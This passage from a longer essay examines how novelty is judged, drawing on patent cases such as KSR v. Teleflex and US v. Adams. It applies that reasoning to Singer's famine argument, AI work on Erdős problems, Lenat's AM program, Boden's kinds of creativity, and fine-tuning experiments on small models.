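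A source can also anticipate something its author never noticed, which lawyers call inherent anticipation. In an example from USPTO's *Requirements of Rejection Based on Inherency; Burden of Proof* (2024), a patent claimed a corrosion-resistant titanium alloy with 0.2 to 0.4 percent molybdenum and 0.6 to 0.9 percent nickel. A Russian article had described an alloy with 0.25 percent molybdenum and 0.75 percent nickel but had not mentioned corrosion. The article anticipated the claim because an alloy of that composition resists corrosion whether or not anybody knows it. In another case, an old patent on a conical spout for oil cans anticipated a cone for dispensing popcorn. But the feature must necessarily be present, not just possibly, and a source that describes a broad category doesn't inherently disclose everything in it.

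If inherent anticipation applied directly to arguments, any text that brought together the premises of a valid argument would anticipate its conclusion, even if no reader had ever drawn it. A person who built something from the Russian alloy got its resistance to corrosion without knowing about it, but a person who accepts some premises and never draws the conclusion will not act on it. So it makes sense to treat a conclusion that no one has drawn as new, even though patent law would not treat an unnoticed property that way.

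### What makes a new thing obvious

In *Graham*, the patent was for a clamp that protected plow shanks in rocky soil, and it combined old mechanical parts. The U.S. Supreme Court held it invalid and set out what a court must establish before deciding whether an invention was obvious:

- what the prior art contains;
- how the claimed invention differs from it;
- what level of ordinary skill people in the field have.

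The Court added that other circumstances might help show whether an invention was obvious, such as commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and others' failed attempts. Lawyers call these secondary considerations. They are useful because a judge can assess them without being an engineer. If competent people wanted something for decades and failed to make it, it probably wasn't obvious.

These inquiries still govern US practice, as the USPTO confirmed in 2024 guidance. The main change is that, for patents under the current statute, examiners now ask what was obvious before the filing date rather than at the time of invention.

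### The adjustable pedal and the sensor

*KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court's main modern decision on obviousness, was about a gas pedal. In older cars, the pedal pulls a cable that opens valves in the engine. In the 1990s, manufacturers increasingly used computers to control these valves, which required an electronic sensor to measure how far the driver had pressed the pedal. Since the 1970s, inventors had also been designing pedals that a driver could slide forward or back, which helped shorter people in cars with deep footwells.

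Steven Engelgau patented a combination of the two. Claim 4 described an adjustable pedal with a sensor attached to its fixed support. The sensor responded to a pivot that stayed in place when the driver adjusted the pedal forward or back. Teleflex held the exclusive license to the patent. Its competitor KSR had designed an adjustable pedal for Ford. When General Motors wanted one for trucks with computer-controlled engines, KSR added a ready-made sensor to its design. Teleflex sued, and KSR replied that claim 4 was obvious.

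The relevant prior art looked like this:

| Earlier work | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Asano's patent | An adjustable pedal with a pivot that stays fixed |
| Redding's patent | An adjustable pedal with a pivot that moves |
| Smith's patent | Advice to put the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly, so that the wires don't wear out |
| Rixon's patent | An adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, which had the problem of worn wires |
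| An earlier patent on pedal sensors | A sensor on the pivot of a pedal |
| Chevrolet trucks of 1994 | A separate sensor mounted next to the pedal and engaged with its pivot |

None of these contained every element of claim 4. Asano's pedal had no sensor, and Rixon's had one in the wrong place. The dispute was therefore about obviousness. The Patent Office had rejected a broader version of the claim, which did not require a fixed pivot, as an obvious combination of Redding and Smith. It allowed claim 4 because it required a fixed pivot, but Engelgau had not listed Asano's patent, and the examiner did not have it.

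The trial court defined a person of ordinary skill as someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, who was familiar with pedal controls, and it ruled for KSR. The Federal Circuit reversed, using the "teaching, suggestion or motivation" test. Under this test, anyone challenging a patent on a combination must identify a reason to combine the parts in the prior art, the nature of the problem or the knowledge of a skilled person. The Federal Circuit found no such reason, because Asano had wanted to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant, Engelgau had wanted a simpler and cheaper electronic pedal, and Smith's patent had nothing to do with adjustable pedals.

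The Supreme Court thought that the test contained a helpful insight. Nearly every invention combines known things, so showing that each part already existed doesn't prove that the combination was obvious. There must also have been a reason to combine them. But the Court objected that the Federal Circuit had turned this insight into a rigid formula. The lower court had considered only the problem that Engelgau was trying to solve, though any known need in the field can supply a reason. It had also assumed that a designer would ignore Asano's pedal because Asano had built it for another purpose. The Court replied that a skilled person can fit earlier patents together like pieces of a puzzle and is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton".

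The Federal Circuit had also refused to consider whether the combination was obvious to try. The Supreme Court said this can matter when there is pressure to solve a problem and only a few predictable solutions exist. The Court also rejected the idea that the danger of hindsight justified excluding common sense. It warned against relying too heavily on published documents, because people in many fields seldom write about obvious techniques.

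Under the resulting rule, a combination of familiar elements by known methods is probably obvious if it only gives predictable results. The Court gave the example of an earlier case about a paving machine with a radiant-heat burner attached. The burner and the machine each did what they would have done separately, so the combination was obvious. In *KSR*, the market was moving toward electronic pedals, and a designer who began with Asano's pedal only had to decide where to put the sensor. Smith's patent and the trouble with Rixon's wires both gave the designer reason to choose a part that didn't move, and the pivot was the most obvious one, so the Court held claim 4 invalid.

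This is relevant to the complaint that language models only recombine existing ideas. If recombination ruled out invention, hardly any patents would be valid. It is more useful to ask whether a competent person with the same materials would have expected the result.

### The battery that experts did not believe in

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the patent in *US v. Adams* (1966), although every part of the invention was also familiar. Adams's battery had one electrode of magnesium and the other of cuprous chloride, a copper compound. A user could store it dry for as long as necessary and start it by adding water. It gave a nearly constant voltage, was light for its capacity, and worked from -65 to 200 degrees Fahrenheit.

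The government, which had used the battery without telling Adams, argued that he had only substituted magnesium for zinc and cuprous chloride for silver chloride in an old design. Earlier documents had mentioned both magnesium and cuprous chloride as battery materials. The Court answered that if these were equivalent substitutes, the new battery should have performed like the old ones. It performed far better, and the government admitted that nobody had expected this.

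Earlier work had also discouraged the combination, or in patent language "taught away" from it. A 1928 patent reported that attempts to build a battery with magnesium had failed. People in the field believed a water-activated battery needed fluids that would damage magnesium. They also thought a battery was impractical if it heated up in normal use and kept running when disconnected, as Adams's did. The government pointed to an 1880 patent that listed magnesium as one electrode and cuprous chloride as an ingredient of the other. When Adams's expert tried to build that battery, the attempt caused a fire and then an explosion. The Court held that a device that doesn't work can't anticipate one that does.

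Army scientists watched a demonstration in 1942 and did not believe the battery was workable. A specialist at the National Bureau of Standards found the data "far from convincing". By November 1943 the Army had changed its mind, and some of the doubters later patented improvements. The experts' initial disbelief is good evidence that the result was not predictable, because they gave their opinion before they knew the battery worked.

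### Singer's argument as a patent claim

Suppose an examiner had to decide whether Singer's famine argument was new in 1971. The closest earlier sources include Thomas Aquinas, whom Singer quotes, and the English political philosopher William Godwin. In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that whatever people have in excess of their needs is owed to the poor by natural right. In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), Godwin says that people must use their property, time and abilities to do as much good as they can, and that a rich man who holds back any of his property from this purpose is a delinquent.

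| Element of Singer's argument | Aquinas | Godwin |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering and death from want are bad | Implied | Implied |
| People must prevent such things unless it costs something of comparable moral importance | No: the duty mainly concerns what the giver has left over | A broader duty: do the most good possible |
| Distance makes no difference | No: other things being equal, givers should favor those close to them | Implied by his demand for impartiality |
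| The presence of other possible helpers makes no difference | No: the duty covers those whom nobody else would help | Not stated |
| People in rich countries can relieve a distant famine by giving | No | No |
| Giving is a duty and not charity | Yes, for what is left over | Yes |
| A simple rescue supports the principle | No | No: his own rescue case is controversial |

In Godwin's rescue case, Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid are caught in a fire, and only one of them can be saved. Godwin says the rescuer should choose Fénelon, who will do more for humanity, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother. Many readers reject this verdict, which makes the case a much less comfortable starting point than Singer's drowning child.

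Aquinas does not anticipate Singer's argument, because he shares only part of its conclusion and limits the duty in two ways that Singer expressly rejects. Godwin comes closer. Anyone who adds the facts about Bengal to his principle can derive a duty to give, which is some reason to say that his book inherently contained Singer's conclusion. But the book did not include those facts, and a general instruction to do the most good covers an unlimited number of actions without specifying any. Neither source contains Singer's whole argument, which includes the weaker principle and the pond.

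Non-obviousness is harder to judge, first because it requires describing an ordinarily skilled ethicist. A reasonable choice for 1971 is someone with a doctorate in moral philosophy who knew the main theories, followed the journals and read a newspaper. This person would have known about utilitarianism and the refugees in Bengal. If utilitarianism is true, rich people ought to give away a lot of money. That conclusion was a predictable application of a familiar theory to a pressing need, much like putting a sensor on Asano's pedal.

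But Singer tried to reach the conclusion from a principle that people who reject utilitarianism might accept. Some of the literature taught away from this approach. J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958) had defended a category of good acts that go beyond duty, and many people put donations to distant strangers in that category. An ethicist who agreed with them might not have expected a case as ordinary as a child drowning in a pond to support a duty to give to the point of real sacrifice.

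A skeptic could object that philosophers routinely generalize from a clear case and apply the principle to a less clear one. An ethicist of ordinary creativity who wanted to argue for famine relief without relying on utilitarianism would probably have tried this, since there were few other ways to proceed. This objection is stronger against the method than against the particular principle, because Singer had to find one weak enough to seem uncontroversial but strong enough to require aid to Bengal. The conclusion was therefore probably obvious to utilitarians, but the argument can reasonably be considered non-obvious.

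### Moral counterparts of need, failure and disbelief

The secondary considerations also have counterparts in ethics. A long-felt need would be a moral problem that people had long recognized but could not deal with using the ideas they had. Sexual harassment fits this well, since Carmita Wood and Farley's students had all run into it before it had a name. The failure of others would be earlier, unsuccessful attempts to solve the same problem. Complaints about individual bosses failed in this way because they did not establish that the wrong had anything to do with equality at work.

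Judges, like the experts who first rejected the battery, have rejected an idea that their field later adopted. In *Corne v. Bausch & Lomb* (1975), a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a case brought by two women whose supervisor had made sexual advances to them, treating his conduct as a personal inclination and not as sex discrimination. Eleven years later, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*, the Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment could be sex discrimination.

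Such evidence is weaker in ethics than in engineering. The Army's scientists changed their minds because they tested the battery. Judges and philosophers may change theirs because of better arguments, or because of fashion, political pressure or the retirement of colleagues who disagreed. An ethicist who calls a conclusion absurd may find the argument surprising, or may have heard it often and always thought it was wrong. Commercial success is no better a guide. Teachers all over the world assign Singer's essay, but perhaps partly because it is short and clear and students like to argue about it.

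### Rediscovery and the Erdős problems

Patent law compares an invention with what was already available to the public, whether or not the inventor knew of it. An engineer who independently designed Asano's pedal would get no patent. This test is reasonable for deciding who should have a monopoly, but less suitable for judging what somebody can do, because a person who independently reaches an old result may be as able as the person who reached it first. Margaret Boden therefore distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history.

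An AI system may also have found a result in print, rather than inventing or rediscovering it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on his website. Bloom called the announcement a misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant that he did not know of a published solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

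This was a literature search, and a useful one, since some of the papers were hard to find. The solutions looked new only in comparison with Bloom's list, because they were already in the public record and in whatever the model read during the search.

AI systems did later produce solutions of their own. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the main source of a proof for problem 728, and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In the same month, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, described running a Google system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The paper reported results on 13 problems, of which five had solutions that seemed new and eight had earlier solutions that the system identified. It also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces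 a proof from its training data without indicating that it has done so.

By late 2026, AI had found published solutions to some Erdős problems and had also produced solutions with no known earlier source. The October 2025 mistake was no longer a good guide to what AI could do in mathematics, but it still showed how novelty can be misjudged. The same mistake would be easier to make in ethics. Mathematicians can state a problem exactly and tell whether a paper solves it, whereas two moral arguments may express the same principle in different words or use the same words for different principles.

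### No working model

Adams could pour water into his battery and let the Army measure the voltage, but a moral claim can't be demonstrated this way. If people acted on Singer's principle and saved many lives, this would show only that the principle had good effects. Someone who thinks it too demanding could agree with that and still reject the principle.

The comparison with patent law holds in part, because an invalid argument should not anticipate a valid one for the same conclusion, just as an exploding battery can't anticipate a working one. People can check validity without settling any moral question. Premises are harder to check, so a new premise can be novel and non-obvious simply by being bizarre. For example, no ethicist in 1971 would have predicted a duty to give money only to people whose names begin with a vowel. Patent law keeps out inventions that are merely strange by requiring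 them to be useful and to work.

Hindsight is also a greater danger with arguments. The WIPO text of *KSR* contains a warning, taken from *Graham*, against reading an invention back into the earlier work. With a pedal, judges can compare dated drawings and see which parts were missing. But a good argument persuades people by making its conclusion look as if it had been there all along. The clearer Singer's steps are, the more readers will feel that they could have taken them. To guard against this, a researcher could give ethicists the premises of an unpublished argument and record how many drew the conclusion before seeing it. Nobody can now run this test on Singer's argument, because ethicists already know its conclusion.

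Whether an idea looks new also depends on who words the claim. The examiner rejected Engelgau's broad claim at once but allowed a narrower one. A patent's exact wording determines what a court has to compare, and a rival can challenge it. A moral argument has no official claim, so an admirer can describe it so narrowly that nothing anticipates it, and a critic can describe it so broadly that Aquinas or Godwin already had it. The chart above would show much less novelty if it had only two rows, one for the badness of famine and the other for the duty to give.

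### When capable AI raises the standard

Obviousness depends on the level of ordinary skill, and that level can rise. *Graham* noted that technology had advanced rapidly and that inventors had to be aware of more fields than before. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott points out that a skilled person uses the normal tools of the field. Once researchers in a field routinely use AI systems that can invent, the skilled person should be a researcher with such a system, and eventually the system itself. More inventions will be obvious to these systems as they improve, and Abbott argues that almost everything will be if they become capable enough.

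Abbott suggests that courts could ask whether a standard AI system can reproduce an invention without much difficulty. For moral arguments, the test would need a system that wasn't trained on the argument in question. A current language model can produce Singer's argument on request because it was trained on the essay and thousands of discussions of it. To find out whether the argument was obvious in 1971, one would need to train a model only on text from before that year and ask it about famine without hinting at the answer.

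Suppose that ethicists come to use language models routinely, and that a model reaches a conclusion no human has drawn. Suppose also that it would reach the same conclusion for anyone who supplied the same premises. Under Abbott's standard, the conclusion would be new in the public record but obvious to the ordinary ethicist, who has the same model. A patent office would have good reason to refuse a monopoly on it, but people who had accepted the premises for years without seeing where they led would still have learned something from it.

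## AM, the program said to have discovered mathematics

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In 1976 a program called AM seemed to prove her wrong by starting from simple ideas about sets and arriving at prime numbers. Its critics, and eventually its author, tried to work out how much of the mathematics had come from the program.

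### Turing's reply to Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing answered several versions of Lovelace's objection, including the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied with the saying that there is nothing new under the sun, and asked how anyone can be certain that their original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known principles.

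Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise people. Turing said that machines often surprised him because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection depended on the false assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still not know what the program will do.

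But surprise doesn't show who originated an idea, since a programmer's mistake can also be surprising. Later in the paper, Turing offered a more useful comparison. An idea put into a machine might produce one response and then die away, like the sound of a struck piano string. But in an atomic pile above a certain size, a single neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to ideas in that way.

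### From sets to prime numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford University. According to *AM* (Lenat, 1976), the program began with 115 concepts, including union, equality and deleting an item from a set, but not numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalizations, and most slots were empty at first. Lenat also gave AM about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for filling the slots, proposing new concepts and estimating how interesting a concept was.

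AM kept an agenda of tasks, each with a list of reasons for doing it and a priority based on those reasons. It repeated the same steps:

1. Take the task with the highest priority, such as finding examples of equal sets.
2. Run the heuristics that apply to it.
3. Store the results, and give any sufficiently interesting new concept a record of its own.
4. Add the tasks that the heuristics suggest, or raise the priority of an existing task if there is a new reason for it.

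AM reached numbers through equality. When it looked for examples of equal sets, it found very few. One of its heuristics was to weaken any test with ten times as many failures as passes, and the weakened test was "has the same length as".

The computer scientist Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, who partly rebuilt AM, explains the next step. A rule called CANONIZE took a strict test and a weaker one and looked for a function *f* that would turn the weaker test into the strict one:

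$$\text{same-size}(x,y)\iff\text{equal}(f(x),f(y))$$

AM found a function that replaced every item in a list with the symbol T. A list containing a fish, a hat and a moon became (T, T, T), and so did every other list of three things. Lists of Ts therefore behaved like counting numbers. AM then restricted its operations to these lists, which produced arithmetic. For example, joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives a list of five Ts.

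AM inverted multiplication to get the operation of finding a number's divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors include the primes. AM also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. It restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

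Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. He conceded that it had found no mathematics new to humanity on its own. Many of its other concepts were worthless, such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then put the answer, true or false, into a set. AM's results also got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. In this it was more like Turing's piano string, which falls quiet after it is struck, than his atomic pile, in which one neutron can set off a growing reaction.

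### What Lenat put in

When the physicist Stephen Wolfram first met Lenat in the early 1980s, Lenat told him that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls asking him, "What did you put in? What did you get out?"

Lenat's published account made this hard to answer. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that artificial intelligence researchers often built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others little to build on. They used AM as their example and found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that very little work had built on the apparent breakthrough.

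Lenat's description of the discoveries supports this complaint. His abstract lists unique factorization among the theorems AM rediscovered, but AM could not prove anything and only conjectured the theorem from examples. Lenat counted a concept as "discovered" once AM had formulated it as a separate thing and rated it worth investigating. This definition is clear, but it requires less than many readers would expect.

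Accounts of how AM reached prime numbers also differ. Lenat's overview presents the heuristic about extreme cases as a plausible route. Haase says that AM found that some factorizations were pairs, collected these, and then examined which numbers had them. In Haase's account of Goldbach's conjecture, the sums of primes were "exactly the even numbers", which can't be quite right because 2 + 3 = 5. Such descriptions make it hard to tell which rule led to which result.

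The discovery of numbers depended partly on Lenat's interpretation. AM produced lists of Ts, and Lenat named them "Numbers". Haase argues that AM had only selected one list to stand for all lists of the same length. Lenat supplied the connection between that list and a general idea such as threeness. The rule CANONIZE also recognized only a few ways of grouping lists, which the program's code fixed in advance. It comes close to being a hint, because AM used it successfully only once, to produce numbers.

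### Mathematics in the Lisp code

AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy had designed with close ties to the foundations of mathematics. Lenat later explained in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that AM worked by making small changes to this code, such as removing part of a definition or feeding the result of one operation into another. Because of Lisp's ties to mathematics, he wrote, a small change to a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful one. Lenat and John Seely Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984).

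The step from equality to length shows how this could happen. In Lisp, a programmer can define equality for lists roughly like this:

*Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty, their first items are equal, and the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other.*

If a program deletes the condition about first items, the definition only checks that the two lists run out at the same time, so it now defines having the same length, the idea on which counting depends. If the programmer had stored equality as a finished table of equal pairs, deleting an entry would only have left a gap in the table.

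Lenat found further evidence when he built AM's successor, EURISKO, which was meant to discover new heuristics. When the program changed heuristics written as large pieces of Lisp code, they almost always became useless or harmful. He then designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, and small changes usually gave meaningful results again. This suggests that AM's success had depended largely on the choice of language.

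It was not a controlled experiment, however. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. Lenat had tried some variations. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there, so its heuristics were useful for more than reaching numbers. But he found that a few starting concepts, such as equality, had a very large effect on what AM did.

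Haase adds that a program can succeed only if it can use its new concepts to make more. CANONIZE could do nothing further with the lists of Ts it had produced. Haase's condition makes Turing's comparison with the atomic pile more exact, because a chain of discoveries can keep growing only if each one can set off others.

McCarthy and Lenat did not give AM the concept of a prime number, but they supplied a notation in which numbers were a few steps from sets. Part of what was new in AM's output therefore came from their choice of representation.

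The same thing could happen with a program that changes moral rules. Suppose a programmer writes the rule "if someone is nearby, is in danger, and can be rescued with little sacrifice, rescue them" and stores the three conditions separately. Deleting "is nearby" gives a duty to help strangers in Bengal, much like the moderate version of Singer's principle. The deletion is easy because the programmer had already made nearness a separate condition. Deleting "is in danger" gives a duty to rescue people who are safe, so someone also has to choose between the results.

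### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden described two other kinds of creativity besides combinational creativity, and *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) summarizes them. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, the range of ideas that a set of rules allows. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes different ideas possible. One of Boden's examples of transformation is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had thought only of chains.

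In Boden's terms, AM's numbers were new to their creator, whose baseline was its 115 starting concepts, but not new in history. AM also proposed studying numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915. Wiggins (2006) points out in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* that there are intermediate cases, because an idea can be old in one society and new in another.

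Wiggins also tried to make Boden's scheme exact. His version has four main parts:

- *U*, the universe of all possible concepts, whether or not anyone's rules allow them;
- *R*, the rules that decide which of these concepts belong to the conceptual space *C*;
- *T*, the creator's strategy for moving from one concept to another;
- *E*, the rules for evaluating what the creator finds.

In simplified notation:

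$$C=\{c\in U:\ R\text{ admits }c\}$$

In the town that recognizes only wrongs against property, *R* admits a rule against taking a neighbor's letters but not a rule against reading letters that their owner has lent. Suppose the townspeople's strategy *T* is to start with one kind of property and ask about similar kinds. They may find that it is wrong to take rainwater from a neighbor's barrel, which is an exploration. If they never ask about the property of people who have died, they will miss some rules that *R* admits, which a new strategy would let them reach. The idea that reading can itself be a wrong would require a change to *R*.

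Wiggins shows that separating *R* from *T*, which Boden had not done, weakens Boden's view that transformation is generally more significant than exploration. One creator may find something extremely important that the existing rules allowed but that was hard to reach. Another may change *R* in a way that adds only one minor concept, *c*, so that the new space is $C\cup\{c\}$. The exploration is then more significant than the transformation.

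Wiggins's main conclusion is that transformation is exploration one level up. *R* and *T* are themselves expressions in some language, so a creator can search among possible sets of rules just as it searches among concepts. This search has its own universe, strategy and evaluation. At a minimum, a new set of rules is valuable if it makes available a new concept that is valuable under the old evaluation *E*.

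A program that only searches could therefore transform its conceptual space. AM did not do this with its heuristics, which never changed. EURISKO could change its heuristics, and thereby its *T*, and Lenat reported that it found some powerful new ones. But its changes to the code that controlled it always produced bugs.

Wiggins thinks a change counts as transformational only if the creator is in some sense aware of its rules, and he calls an accidental change serendipitous. That distinction may affect how much credit the creator deserves, but an accidental change can lead to the same new ideas as a deliberate one.

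Whether a change counts as transformation also depends on the starting point. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) defines transformation as a learner's change from one hypothesis to another after further experience. Under this definition, we can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only if we specify when the exploration begins. For example, a language model may have learned the new rules during training, so a change of rules that might count as the model's own when measured from before training might not count when measured from the prompt.

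### Changes to axioms

Schapiro and colleagues use a graph to explain why some changes have greater effects than others. Each node in the graph is a constraint on what a science allows, and an arrow leads from each constraint to any broader one on which it depends. The arrows never form a circle. An axiom is a node that depends on nothing else, and every other node is a rule. The "transformative potential" of a node *v* is the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or through others:

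$$T(v)=|\text{depends}(v)|$$

Their theorem is that if the graph contains any rules, the node with the greatest potential is an axiom. The proof is short. Suppose it were a rule, *r*. Then *r* depends on some other node, *u*. Everything that depends on *r* also depends on *u*, and so does *r* itself:

$$|\text{depends}(u)|\ge|\text{depends}(r)|+1$$

So *r* does not have the greatest potential after all.

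One of their examples is relativity. When Einstein replaced Newton's absolute space and time, physicists also had to change the formula for momentum, from $p=mv$ to $p=mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. Another is geometry, where the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees depends on Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got triangles whose angles have a different sum.

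The theorem is about the node with the most dependents, so it doesn't show that every axiom matters more than every rule. An axiom on which nothing depends has a potential of zero. The measure also counts only how many nodes a change could affect. It doesn't reflect how much each node would change or whether the change would be an improvement.

Schapiro and colleagues think their theory best suits formal fields such as mathematics and computer science. Ethics is a difficult case because its claims often support each other. Singer's principle supports the judgment that a passer-by must save the drowning child, but the judgment also supports the principle. A graph without cycles can't show both, so someone drawing it would have to decide which is the axiom.

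The women at Cornell caused a large change while keeping their most basic premise, which concerned equal chances at work. In the graph, their new concept would be a rule with less potential than that premise. It had a large effect because so many cases fell under it.

### How Boden's kinds fit moral ideas

Boden's kinds roughly match the three ways in which a moral idea can be new, but each match has exceptions:

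| What is new | Closest kind | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| A synthesis | Combinational | Combining the testimony at Cornell also produced a new concept |
| An inference | Exploratory | A search can find an idea that does not follow from earlier ones |
| A premise | Transformational | A new premise may fit within the existing rules, and a transformation may only remove a premise |

The mismatch arises because Boden's kinds describe how someone arrives at an idea, while "premise", "inference" and "synthesis" describe how the idea relates to a baseline. AM reached Goldbach's conjecture by exploration but did not derive it from its definitions, and in 1976 nobody knew whether anyone could. In the town's case, a rule against taking rainwater may be a new premise if no existing rule implies it, even though it fits the town's idea of a wrong. A reader who gives up Singer's principle after reading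 Timmerman's story about Lisa has changed the axioms without yet adding one.

A new moral premise is also hard to evaluate because it may change the standard used to judge it. Kekulé changed the rules about the shapes of molecules, but chemists could still judge his proposal by how well it explained their data. If the townspeople judge every proposed wrong by what property someone lost, they will reject the rule about reading letters, however good it is. Wiggins leaves for later work the question of how a discovery can change the rules for evaluating discoveries.

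These categories can still help in designing tests, and researchers have begun to look for Boden's kinds of creativity in small trained networks.

### Whether all thought is recombination

A skeptic could say that AM, EURISKO and every later program only rearranged what people had given them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar claim about people in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He thought the mind could create only by combining, rearranging, enlarging or reducing materials from experience. Someone who thinks of a golden mountain, he wrote, only joins the ideas of gold and a mountain, which they already had. His moral example was a virtuous horse, which people can imagine because they know virtue from their own feelings and can combine it with the shape of a horse.

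If Hume is right, Singer and the women at Cornell also arrived at their ideas by recombination. A skeptic who thinks recombination rules out originality must then deny that their ideas were original. If the skeptic accepts that they were, recombination alone can't disqualify a machine.

The skeptic could reply that Hume was wrong about people. Hume himself allowed one exception, that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade. Other philosophers have argued that some concepts, such as cause, do not come from experience at all. But a skeptic who argues this way has to say what people do besides recombining, and then show that machines can't do it.

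The word "recombination" also means little until someone says what the elements are. Every English sentence rearranges the same 26 letters, but that doesn't make Singer's work unoriginal. The charge of recombination is much more serious when the elements are whole moral claims, but it is also more often false. AM's elements were small pieces of Lisp code. They did not include "prime number", although AM could reach that concept from them in a few steps.

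A better objection concerns the source of the materials. Hume thought people got theirs from the senses and their own feelings, and that someone who lacked the experience would lack the idea. A mild-mannered person, he wrote, can form no idea of lasting revenge or cruelty. AM had only what Lenat gave it, and a language model has mostly other people's testimony, whereas the women at Cornell also had their own experiences. If this difference matters, it is because the model has different evidence, and it would matter just as much if the model did more than recombine.

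The other difference is selection. Anyone can join "golden" to every noun in the dictionary, but very few of the results will be worth considering. AM produced its operation for putting true or false into a set by recombination, just as it produced prime numbers. Lenat wrote the heuristics that rated some concepts above others, and then chose which results to name and report. Anyone who credits a program with a new moral idea should therefore find out how many other ideas it produced and who discarded them.

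## Small models whose training data are fully known

When a large language model states a moral principle, a critic can always suspect that an obscure blog post stated it first. Developers seldom publish all of a model's training data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read in full. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that originality is hard to establish when a model has been trained on the whole internet. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether language models have produced original research ideas.

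Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training examples themselves, usually about invented people or meaningless symbols. They can then prove that an output was not among the examples and work out which examples it depends on. To save effort, they usually fine-tune (further train) a model that has already learned ordinary language. The earlier training can supply general skills, but not facts that the researchers have just made up.

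### Siblings that never appeared together

Nagarajan and colleagues built two tasks to imitate combinational creativity and two to imitate exploratory creativity. In Sibling Discovery, one of the combinational tasks, five parents have 500 children each. Every training example lists two children and then their parent. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, on 50,000 of these triplets. About 1.25 million correct triplets are possible if the order of the children counts, so the training set contained at most 4 percent of them. The model then had to produce correct triplets that were not in the training set.

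Suppose that two of the training examples are:

1. g, f, Y
2. e, d, Y

The first example shows that Y is a parent of g, and the second that Y is a parent of e. The model could therefore write "e, g, Y", although no example puts e and g together. It would earn nothing for copying "e, d, Y", for naming the wrong parent, or for writing "e, g, Y" a second time. The researchers took 1,024 outputs and calculated:

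$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of different outputs that are correct and not in the training set}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

The score depended heavily on the training method. In ordinary next-token training, a model predicts each item in an example from the correct earlier items. The parent comes after both children, so the model can predict it by looking up the parent they share. The model therefore has to learn directly which child can follow which, instead of learning to make up a triplet the easy way, by choosing a parent first and then two of its children. This takes far more examples, because there are about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings but 2,500 links between parents and children.

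Multi-token training adds a second exercise, in which the model predicts all three items at once from placeholders. The shortcut doesn't work in this exercise because the model isn't given the children. With this method, Gemma scored nearly five times as high on the two combinational tasks, even though the researchers had chosen a training setting that favored ordinary training. When models with ordinary training failed, they mostly repeated their training examples and seldom wrote nonsense. So if a model only repeats its data, the cause may be how its developers trained it, and another method might do better. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between the methods to shrink as the number of examples grows, and they did not test models that write out their reasoning.

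Although the task imitates combinational creativity, "e, g, Y" is also a new inference. It follows from the two examples and the rule that a triplet is two children and their parent. No example states that rule, so the model has to learn it from the pattern.

One of the exploratory tasks, Circle Construction, has a stricter standard for novelty. The model lists the connections between nine points in scrambled order, and the list is correct if the connections form a circle when put in order. Two lists that scramble the connections in the same way count as duplicates even if the points have different names. Nagarajan and colleagues compare such duplicates to stories with the same plot but different characters.

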